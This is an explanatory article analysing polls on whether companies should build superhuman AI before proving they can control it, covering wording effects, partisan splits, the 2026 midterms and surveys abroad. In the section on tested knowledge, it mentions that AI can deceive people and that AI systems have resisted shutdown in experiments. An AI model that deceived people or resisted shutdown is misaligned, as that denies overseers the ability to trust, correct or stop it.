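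This is good evidence that mentioning slower progress doesn't greatly reduce support for safety rules. It is weaker evidence of how strict people want the rules to be. The word "maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist and that someone wants to remove them, and Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. In August 2026, Rutgers University researchers offered people a choice between strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation was chosen by 59% and minimal regulation by 25%.

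In another part of the Gallup survey, agreement shrank when the question became more specific. Almost everyone (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When Gallup asked who should make those rules, allowing more than one answer, 54% named the US government, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules and 16% would let each company write its own. The control-first statement is more like the first question, since it states a principle without saying who would enforce it.

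### Comparing one poll with another

After the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked about a pause on AI in three different wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, then put a more cautious version of the question to 2,444 adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause, 25% would oppose it and 20% were neutral.

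One of YouGov's wordings mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter. Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" had, and added a short account of why other technology leaders disagreed. They suggest this more neutral wording may explain the lower support. It may, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause, so hearing a brief objection probably didn't reduce support for it much. The two polls also drew on different groups of volunteers and adjusted their samples differently.

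Another result from the same survey shows why such comparisons are risky. Elsey and Moss found that 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had asked a very similar question and found 55%. That 15-point difference is larger than the difference between the pause results.

The two polls differed even more on whether AI would do more good than harm. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good, against 48% in Elsey and Moss's later survey, which offered more gradations of good and harm. Monmouth had also described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss point out may bring hostile machines to mind. Descriptions of superhuman AI could have similar effects, but a poll that doesn't describe it leaves people to imagine it.

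The name for the technology may matter less than how it is described. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites a 2018 survey that asked people which applications used "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". The answers were much the same whichever term people saw. The review concludes that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask.

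Sampling is a particular weakness. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used random samples. Another 39% recruited people online and tried to make the sample representative, and 43% recruited online without quotas or adjustments. The field also has few standard questions that researchers have tested and reused. When two polls on AI differ by ten points, there is usually no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the wording.

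According to the review, readers should also check whether a summary leaves out middle answers. In one British survey, the largest group of adults, 43%, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28% thought it had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the reverse. Someone who saw only the last two figures would conclude that pessimism was the most common view.

### After hearing both sides

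Most people answer a poll question in a few seconds, but the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs respondents and asks them to judge arguments for and against a proposal before they decide. According to its report *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side of the debate check the material for accuracy and balance.

In July and August 2025 the program surveyed 1,202 adults in this way. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test before anyone could use them. The government or an approved independent body would run the test. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each one was.

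In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79% of respondents favoured the proposal at the end and 20% opposed it. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. The most persuasive objection, at 69%, was that federal officials could use the tests to impose their own political bias. Since only 20% opposed the proposal, at least 49% found that objection convincing but did not oppose the proposal.

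These ratings show how a poll that presents only one side can mislead. Sixty per cent found it convincing that the government should step in only once there is clear evidence of a problem. A sponsor who opposed regulation could have presented that argument alone and reported that most Americans want the government to wait. But after reading all the material, the same people backed testing in advance by about four to one.

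How strongly people reacted to the arguments was a better guide to their final decision than whether they found them convincing at all. Between 33% and 47% found each argument for testing "very" convincing, compared with 19% to 25% for each argument against. An agree/disagree question with no degrees of agreement, like the one in June 2026, can't measure this difference.

The program's respondents also rated the proposal from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Seventy per cent gave it a 6 or higher. At least 9% of the sample therefore voted for the proposal while finding it no better than tolerable, though most supporters rated it higher than that.

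This result gives some support to the view that the public really wants AI to pass a safety test first, but it is limited as evidence about superhuman AI. The program didn't ask for people's views before they read the arguments, so support might have been higher or lower at the start. The final question offered no middle option, such as voluntary testing, and the June 2026 results show how much an alternative can change the answers. The briefing mentioned that some experts fear highly intelligent, autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and that others find this exaggerated, but none of the proposals dealt with building such a system.

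The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a poll of 3,610 registered voters about creating an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. The agency would set standards and could inspect developers for compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. After hearing both sides, including the objection that international agencies may abuse their power, 77% were in favour. In the AI Policy Institute's survey two years later, voters read a sentence or two on each side of a vaguer plan to work with other countries on shared safety standards, and 55% supported it. The longer briefing may have raised support, but the proposals, samples and dates differ too much to be sure.

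Discussing arguments is very different from reading them alone on a screen. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, bring the participants together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey to measure how much discussion changed people's minds. A citizens' assembly meets for longer and writes recommendations.

People have used both methods to discuss AI, but mainly its more ordinary uses. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from four countries online to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents to advise on AI policy in the European Union. Neither exercise was meant to decide whether, or on what conditions, anyone should build superhuman AI. Campaigners want deliberation on a larger scale. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response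 on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks the UN to identify the questions that most need public discussion and to invite citizens' assemblies around the world to discuss them in time for its 2027 meeting on AI governance.

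## Which Americans hold this view, and has it changed over time?

Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to say that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 84% of Democrats, 83% of Republicans and 79% of independents agreed. Other surveys show wider differences by age, sex and knowledge of AI. Change over time is much harder to measure because pollsters have rarely repeated the same question about superhuman AI.

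### Party

The June sample included about 350 Democrats, 340 Republicans and 305 people who chose neither party, most of whom called themselves independents. Each group's margin of error is about seven points, so two groups need to differ by about ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The widest gap here is five points. Among independents, 7% disagreed with the statement, compared with 8% in each party, but 13% were not sure.

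The parties differ more over what the government should do.

| Answer in June 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| Mandatory standards, rather than that ban | 64% | 69% | 66% |
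| Government safety tests of AI models | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% | 55% |

Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban, a gap too large to be due to chance. Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to choose no regulation (24% against 11%), but even they preferred the ban by more than two to one. Republicans were also nine points more likely to choose government testing, possibly because the officials doing the tests would have worked for Donald Trump, but a gap that size between groups this large could be due to chance.

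Democrats and Republicans may agree partly because neither party is closely identified with the issue. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults which party they agreed with on AI policy, 51% said neither. The agreement could fade, as it did on global warming. In 1997 Gallup found Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, after the parties' leaders had taken opposite sides, the gap was more than 30 points.

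### Sex, age, education and use of AI

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 64% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions and 16% were in favour. Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, published the sex and age breakdown of supporters and opponents but not how each group answered, which has to be estimated. Women are about 51% of American adults and were 55% of the opponents. If the weighted sample matched the population, about 69% of women were opposed (0.64 × 0.55 / 0.51), compared with 59% of men. The same calculation gives about 75% for people aged 55 and over and 57% for younger adults. The sample included roughly 1,000 men, 1,000 women and 770 people aged 55 and over, so both gaps are probably real.

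Supporters tended to be younger, with 39% under 35, and two-thirds were men. But only about a fifth of all men and a similar share of all adults under 35 were in favour.

Education made little difference. Opponents had about the same schooling as adults in general, and supporters were only slightly more likely to have a degree. People who used AI a lot were more favourable. Among supporters, 42% used AI tools every day, while 27% of opponents had never used them. The survey doesn't show whether using AI reassures people or whether people who distrust it avoid using it.

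These traits overlap, since young men are more likely to work in technology and use AI often. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them using regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. They used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 adults, part of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series that the Sentience Institute, a US research group, has run since 2021. They measured support for bans by averaging answers to three questions, on banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and AI that can feel.

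Women, older people, conservatives and people with high incomes were somewhat more likely to support the bans. Education had no effect. People who had more contact with AI, including through news and stories about it, were less supportive of slowing AI down but no more or less supportive of bans.

These effects were all small. Demographic traits and contact with AI together explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in people's answers about slowing AI down or banning advanced forms of it. When Bullock and colleagues added to the analysis people's trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself, and how dangerous they thought AI was, the share rose to 46%. People of the same age, sex and politics can therefore easily disagree about a ban, and their opinion of the danger is a much better guide to their positions.

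### Tested knowledge and claimed knowledge

The widest gap in the 2025 survey was between people who did well on a quiz on what AI can already do and people who did badly. Bryson Gillette listed abilities and asked whether AI had each one now, would have it within a certain number of years, or would never have it. The firm classed people with 12 to 16 correct answers as high scorers, those with 8 to 11 as moderate scorers, and those with 7 or fewer as low scorers.

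| Superhuman AI, by test score | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample (approximate number of people) | 24% (480) | 61% (1,220) | 15% (300) |
| Opposed to building it under current conditions | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Ambiguous | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| In favour | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Say possible human extinction is a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Say creating abundance is a good reason to build it | 71% | 67% | 54% |

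The link between knowing more about AI and opposing superhuman AI may partly reflect the test used to measure knowledge, because some of its questions were about dangerous behaviour. Most people knew that AI can recommend films and translate, and that it can't run a successful company. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Knowing those last two facts raised a person's score and also gave them a good reason to want proof of control. A test on how neural networks work, or on which hospitals use AI, might have produced a smaller gap between high and low scorers.

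Low scorers were also less likely to take a clear position on anything. For expert-level AI, 68% of low scorers called curing diseases a good reason to build it, compared with 91% of high scorers, so they were less persuaded by the benefits as well as the risks. Some people presumably answered "not sure" throughout, which would lower both their test score and their recorded opposition. But indecision can't fully explain low scorers' weaker opposition, because they were also ten points more likely than high scorers to favour building superhuman AI.

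Age explains some of the gap too. Among the high scorers, 47% were 55 or over, while the low scorers were younger as a group. Older adults were about 18 points more likely than younger ones to be opposed. Even if none of the low scorers had been 55 or over, age would account for only about 8 of the 23 points (0.47 × 18).

Self-rated knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Among people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Support was 52% among people working in AI, and 39% among technology workers, daily AI users and people who scored low on the test.

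Tested and claimed knowledge can diverge like this because they are only weakly related. Among high scorers, 45% said they had only a basic understanding of AI and 35% claimed a working knowledge, so at most a fifth called themselves advanced or expert. Among low scorers, as many as 28% may have done so. People who use a chatbot all day learn what it is good for, but they don't necessarily learn that AI systems have resisted shutdown in experiments. Many people who work in the industry also have careers that depend on its growth.

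Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks through a survey choosing positive answers will claim expertise, report daily use, support unrestricted development and fail the test. Surveys that recruit volunteers online attract some people like this, especially among the young. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in sample said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

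Respondents could support several approaches at once, so those who supported unrestricted development did not necessarily oppose rules. Among AI workers, 52% supported development with no restrictions, but the most popular approach was slow, heavily regulated development, which must have had at least as much support. The sample of 2,000 adults probably included few AI workers, so their figures are rough.

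### Surveys since 2018

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Americans had no settled view on advanced AI. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 adults that year about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know. Men, people with high incomes and people with programming experience were more supportive, though supporters were a minority in every group. Men and technology workers were also more supportive in 2025.

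About a third of respondents (34%) already expected such machines to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought the outcome could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. The median respondent put the chance of the machines arriving by 2028 at 54%.

The 27% opposition that Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 isn't comparable with either the 57% who opposed expert-level AI under current conditions in 2025 or the 17% who said that year that nobody should ever build it. Opposition seems to have doubled by the first comparison and fallen by the second. The 2018 question didn't offer the option of building the technology only once it was safe, so people who held that view had to choose between supporting, opposing and staying neutral. The 2018 definition also set a lower bar, since a machine that beats the median human at a job may still fall well short of an expert.

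By 2023, most Americans opposed building AI smarter than humans. In the AIMS survey that year, 63% agreed with "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can handle the full range of mental tasks, but the researchers didn't define it. The same year, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov found that 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence.

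The two figures match partly by coincidence, because the questions were different and the AIMS figure is probably too high. The AIMS survey used one-sided statements, including two that contradict each other. 
While 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI development, 37% agreed that they opposed it, so at least about 8% agreed with both. The average answer on banning AI smarter than humans was also mild, at 4.66 on a 1-to-7 scale where 4 is neutral.

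None of the surveys on superhuman AI from 2023, 2025 and 2026 repeated an earlier question word for word. Even Bryson Gillette, which ran surveys in 2025 and 2026, changed the definition and the answer options, and surveyed registered voters instead of all adults the second time. The results therefore show that a majority has held this view since 2023, but not whether that majority has grown.

Most survey questions that researchers have repeated on related subjects show growing unease. In the main AIMS surveys, support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. With about 1,000 people in each sample, either four-point rise could be due to chance, but the total eight-point rise probably isn't. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the first two waves, also reports that more people expected harm from AI in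 2023 than in 2021.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) warn in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that even this trend should be treated with caution. In 2024 they put the same questions to a second sample of 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only 57% of that group supported the ban on sentient AI, nine points fewer than in the main sample. Changing who answers can therefore shift the result by as much as it moved in three years. Changing the wording can do the same. About 70% were in favour in the extra AIMS survey of 2023, which asked about a "global" ban on sentience in robots and AI.

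Answers to similar questions about the pace of AI also suggest a change. In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% said it was too fast. The wording differed, but the answer options were similar enough that much of the 14-point rise is probably real. Concern about a narrower subject, AI's effect on the environment, rose faster. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about this effect rose from 41% to 53% in a year in AP-NORC polling, mostly because of Democrats.

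### AI in the 2026 midterms

Very few Americans put AI at the top of their concerns. In June 2026, the same month as the AI Policy Institute's poll, the polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters to name the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country. In its *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose AI first and 3% chose it second, while 46% chose the cost of living first or second. Even if everyone in that 4% agreed with the control-first statement, about 95% of the people who agree with it would still put at least two other issues ahead of AI.

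Polls taken around the November midterm elections seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. Shortly before the vote, 3% of voters in an NBC News poll said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. After it, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in exit polls, over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their choice, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

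The difference lies mostly in the questions, since voters can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. Polls may also record some anger about data centres as concern about other issues. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters mainly fear higher electricity prices, so someone furious about a data centre may name the cost of living as the biggest issue.

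Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped to get them built. Opinion had moved quickly, since the public was evenly split in a September 2025 poll cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

The issue's effect on who won office is less clear. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Most voters who opposed a data centre in their area backed Democrats, but so did the country as a whole in a very good year for the party. Most Republicans also opposed local data centres, but still voted mainly for Republicans. Reason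 also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their Republican opponents had taken the same side. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that well-funded groups that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

People objected to data centres because of electricity bills, water and the environment, not because of superhuman AI. The two issues may be connected, though. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control.

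In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% of voters thought AI would become a more important political issue, and 15% thought it would become less important. Among Republicans, 69% thought it would become more important.

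## Do people in other countries want the same?

In Britain, 60% of adults would outlaw AI smarter than humans, close to the American figures, and nearly nine in ten want developers to prove that AI is safe before releasing it. Most surveys elsewhere are about AI in general, so they show where people are nervous or hopeful, but not whether people would let a company build superhuman AI before knowing how to control it.

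### Britain

The 60% comes from a poll that YouGov ran for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for laws against superintelligence. On 16 and 17 January 2025, YouGov questioned 2,344 UK adults online about a long list of measures. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports majorities for all of these:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Make developers prove AI is safe before release | 87% |
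| Make developers submit advanced models to the government's AI Safety Institute for testing | 82% |
| Hold companies legally responsible for harm from AI | 82% |
| Monitor large clusters of AI computers | 76% |
| Prohibit AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Give the AI Safety Institute a regulator's powers | 74% |
| Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| License AI development | 71% |
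| Prohibit AI that can improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibit AI smarter than humans | 60% |

ControlAI's summary and Perrigo (2025), *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, which reported the results first, both describe the questions without quoting them. Neither gives the share who opposed each measure, so we don't know how many of the 40% who didn't back the ban on smarter-than-human AI opposed it and how many had no opinion.

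None of the results exactly measures support for building smarter-than-human AI only after proof that it can be controlled. The ban on such AI, at least as ControlAI describes it, had no condition for lifting it. Support for the ban therefore doesn't show how many people would accept the AI after proof of control, and neither do the answers to Bryson Gillette's 2026 question to US voters.

The law in the 87% result sets a condition for releasing AI, not for building it. A company could obey that law and still build a superhuman system for its own use, and the system might escape without being released. The law would also cover every kind of AI, so some respondents were probably thinking of self-driving cars or medical chatbots. The 73% result is about halting "quick" development, and a person who wants that may be content with slow development.

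The poll's most useful evidence about control is that 75% would prohibit AI that can escape its environment, while only 60% would prohibit AI smarter than humans. At least 15% therefore backed the first prohibition but not the second. These people apparently object more to losing control of AI than to its intelligence, which is also the reasoning behind the control-first condition. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a smarter AI might cure diseases and nobody benefits from one that escapes.

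Support for proof of safety before release doesn't depend on ControlAI's wording. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes a late-2025 survey of 1,928 UK adults in which 89% agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe". The statement included the caveat that this might slow things down. It was still one-sided, and people's tendency to agree with statements probably raised the figure, but the mention of delay should have discouraged some from agreeing.

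Britons were much more divided when the alternative sounded attractive. In 2024 the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which generally opposes heavy regulation. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) reports that 43% put responsible development first and 39% put technological leadership first. Neither option mentioned superhuman AI, and a country could pursue both, so the result doesn't contradict ControlAI's. But it suggests that British answers depend on the alternatives offered as much as American ones do.

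Britons also distrust the people who would have to show or judge that AI is safe. Perrigo reports that 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, which draws on a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults, found that 80% didn't trust the government to manage AI. Yet in ControlAI's poll, 74% wanted to give more power to the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the government. People may trust a specialist body more than ministers, or prefer an official check to none.

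Diffusion also found that the public wants AI controlled, but concluded that the country "isn't asking anyone to stop". That can be true of AI in general even if most people want a ban on superhuman AI.

### What British worry measures

Pollsters have asked Britons whether AI worries them far more often than they have asked what companies should be allowed to build. In December 2025, 75% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned, while 20% were not very or not at all concerned. In a related survey that week, 72% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf unless they approved each action first.

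However, few people raise the danger unprompted. Rethink Priorities asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list (*British Public Perception of Existential Risks*, 2024). It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about the same as for natural disasters (10%). People can worry about AI without ranking it among their top three threats, but the gap between this 9% and the 75% in YouGov's survey is so large that much of the concern YouGov found probably came to mind only when people were asked about it.

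Worry about AI has grown since ChatGPT appeared. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial*, published soon after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, reports a ten-point rise in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. Far more people chose nuclear war (55%). The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI was 64%, up 20 points from a year earlier.

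More recent British figures show a similar pattern. ONS (2026), the UK's official statistics office, found in June that 38% of British adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 13% saw more benefits and 43% saw them as equal. In an earlier British survey cited in GovAI's review, 28% saw more risks than benefits. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. That month Ipsos (2026), another polling company, reported record levels of anxiety about technology in Britain.

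Much of this worry has little to do with superhuman AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, singles out privacy and trust. It also reports that half of Britons use AI every week, and many evidently do so despite disliking it. In an April survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, King's College London's *AI and the future of work* found that 48% would rather avoid AI, but 43% expected to use it in future and only 26% did not.

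A survey question about "control" of AI may be about people misusing it rather than companies losing control of it. In September 2026, YouGov asked in *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) about AI companies' ability to "control their models" and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. A company could fail at this even if its model always followed instructions, because the instructions might come from a criminal. Preventing all criminal use also wouldn't guarantee that the company kept control of the model itself.

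### Continental Europe

In January and February 2023, before most of the public debate about superintelligence, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues surveyed 9,350 people in ten European countries, including Britain, and 4,000 in the US (*Preliminary Survey Results*). In Europe, 92% agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management", as did 91% in the US.

Such wide agreement is weak evidence of what people think about superhuman AI, because almost nobody could object to the statement. Both the head of a company racing to build superintelligence and someone who wants to ban AI altogether could agree with it. The survey also defined AI broadly, as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, which includes spam filters.

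Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the question invites people to agree. They put more weight on the change over time, since a habit of agreeing should affect repeated surveys about equally. In 2017 the European Union's Eurobarometer survey asked nearly 28,000 people the same question about "AI and robots", and 88% agreed. The rise to 92% is small, but the share who "totally" agreed went from 53% to 68%. In the US that share rose from 52% in 2018 to 71% in 2023.

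Part of the European increase may come from different survey methods. Eurobarometer's interviewers visited people at home, whereas the polling firm Deltapoll surveyed people online in 2023. Deltapoll's question also left out the word "robots", but this probably mattered little, since the word made no significant difference when researchers tested it in the US in 2018. Pollsters weighted the European sample by age and gender but not education, so it may have included too many graduates.

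In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked adults in Sweden whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 33.9% said it would. Their sampling was better than in most surveys on AI because they invited 4,046 adults chosen at random and posted a paper questionnaire to those who hadn't answered online. Only about one in four replied (1,026 people, between June and October 2024), so people interested in AI may be overrepresented.

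| What Swedes expected AI to lead to | Share |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% |

More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. At least 5% must have expected the first without the second, which is odd if superintelligence means being better than humans at nearly everything. Some may have doubted that machines could do jobs that need hands or human company, such as plumbing or nursing. Others may have pictured the runaway computer of science fiction, which could escape human control without being able to do every job.

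Fors Connolly and colleagues also used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 47% of the sample, were optimists, and about 11% of them expected superintelligence beyond human control. Another 42% of the sample were ambivalent. Most of them expected medical breakthroughs, but 65% of them also expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% of the sample expected little from AI, good or bad.

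Swedish men were more likely than women to be ambivalent rather than optimistic, with odds about one and a half times as high. In the US, by contrast, women are more opposed than men to building superhuman AI. Swedes with higher education were more often optimistic, while education made little difference to American views on superhuman AI.

The Swedish result isn't directly comparable with the much higher figure from the US, where 61% of voters told Bryson Gillette in 2026 that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. The US question was about what would happen with such AI, while answering "yes" in Sweden also required believing that it would exist. Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible, but would be uncontrollable if it existed, would say "no" in Sweden and "little or none" in the US. The surveys were also two years apart.

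The 33.9% also doesn't show how many Swedes would require that people know how to control such AI before building it. Respondents said what they thought would happen, not what they wanted. A person who expects machines to escape human control has a strong reason to want this requirement, but may think trying to stop them is hopeless. Someone else may think such machines won't be built because they trust governments to forbid them.

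### Australia, Asia, Latin America and Africa

Like Americans, Australians prefer a middle course. In the Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026*, the most popular choice was a balanced approach that keeps people safe and allows innovation. When people had to choose between strict and minimal rules, without that option, 69% chose strict rules. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2024), 52% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 45% thought the reverse. Both questions were about AI in general.

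Surveys in Asia, Latin America and Africa are also mostly about AI in general. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

Ipsos's earlier surveys in this series don't show that Asians and Latin Americans care less about controlling superhuman AI, because they asked whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" made people nervous or excited. That phrase brings to mind translation apps, chatbots and shop assistants' jobs. A French illustrator may hate AI for copying her work and never have thought about superintelligence. Someone in Jakarta can love these products and still think that nobody should build a machine that people can't switch off. The Americans who scored highest on Bryson Gillette's 2025 quiz about AI's abilities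 were likewise both enthusiastic and cautious.

In April 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, researchers led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences surveyed 566 people in China about the proposal. About 27% supported the pause, roughly half the level that American pollsters found that spring. About 91% wanted a mandatory framework of ethics, safety and governance for large AI models.

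The sample was small and not random, so the figures are weak evidence of Chinese opinion. They do resemble the American pattern, in which far more people want binding rules than want a halt. But GPT-4 was well short of superhuman, and someone could oppose a pause on its successors and still want proof of control before anyone builds something much stronger.

### Samples and translations

Some of the difference between regions may come from who answers the surveys. Ipsos runs most of its international surveys online, which leaves out people who are never online, and weighting can't add their opinions. Ipsos also cautions that its samples in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Such people are more likely to use AI at work and to gain from it.

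Surveys that reach people offline give a different picture of Latin America. In 2019 Gallup interviewed more than 150,000 people in 142 countries, in person or by telephone, for the World Risk Poll, a project of the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. It asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 49% expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America, 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia.

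In 2025, Pew Research Center interviewed Brazilians face to face and found that about half were more concerned than excited about AI, much the same as in the US. The online samples therefore more likely exaggerate Latin America's enthusiasm than show that opinion has changed since the offline survey. East Asia's optimism is less likely to be a product of online sampling, because the offline survey found it too.

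Translation would cause problems even with perfect samples. The French verb *contrôler* often means to check or inspect, so a literal translation of the control-first statement could suggest that companies need only monitor their systems. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a respondent who wants AI to be *anquan* may be thinking of hackers. Dreksler and colleagues used professional translators and had other people check the results, which catches outright errors but doesn't help when a word has no exact equivalent.

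People in different countries also use the same answer scale differently. In a study of 26 countries published in 2006, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing found that respondents in Spanish-speaking countries were more likely to agree with statements and to choose extreme answers, while Japanese and Chinese respondents more often chose the middle. Agreement with the control-first statement could therefore be higher in Mexico than in Japan even if opinion in the two countries were identical. Asking people to choose between building superhuman AI now and waiting for proof that it can be controlled would make the comparison fairer.

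## What worries lie behind the demand?

About two-thirds of Americans agree that superhuman AI could become impossible to control when pollsters include this in a list of reasons not to build it. Far fewer mention control when they explain in their own words why AI worries them, and more talk about AI weakening human skills and relationships. Most also distrust the heads of the companies building AI, so the demand for control could come from distrust of them as well as of the technology.

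### Reasons chosen from a list

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette showed 2,000 adults six possible risks and six possible benefits of superhuman AI. Respondents said whether each risk was a good or bad reason not to develop it, and whether each benefit was a good or bad reason to develop it.

| Reason not to develop it | Called it good | Reason to develop it | Called it good |
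|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes impossible to control | 66% | Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% |
| Possible human extinction | 66% | Creating abundance and ending scarcity | 66% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% | Competing with other countries | 59% |
| AI replaces human decision-making | 65% | Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% |
| AI improves itself beyond human intervention | 64% | Exploring and colonising space | 56% |
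| Human society and values are transformed | 61% | Expanding human abilities and consciousness | 53% |

Only five points separate the most and least accepted risks, compared with 14 for the benefits. Many respondents probably reacted to superhuman AI as a whole and gave every risk much the same rating. The risks also overlap, since most people would imagine AI causing extinction through a system that nobody can control.

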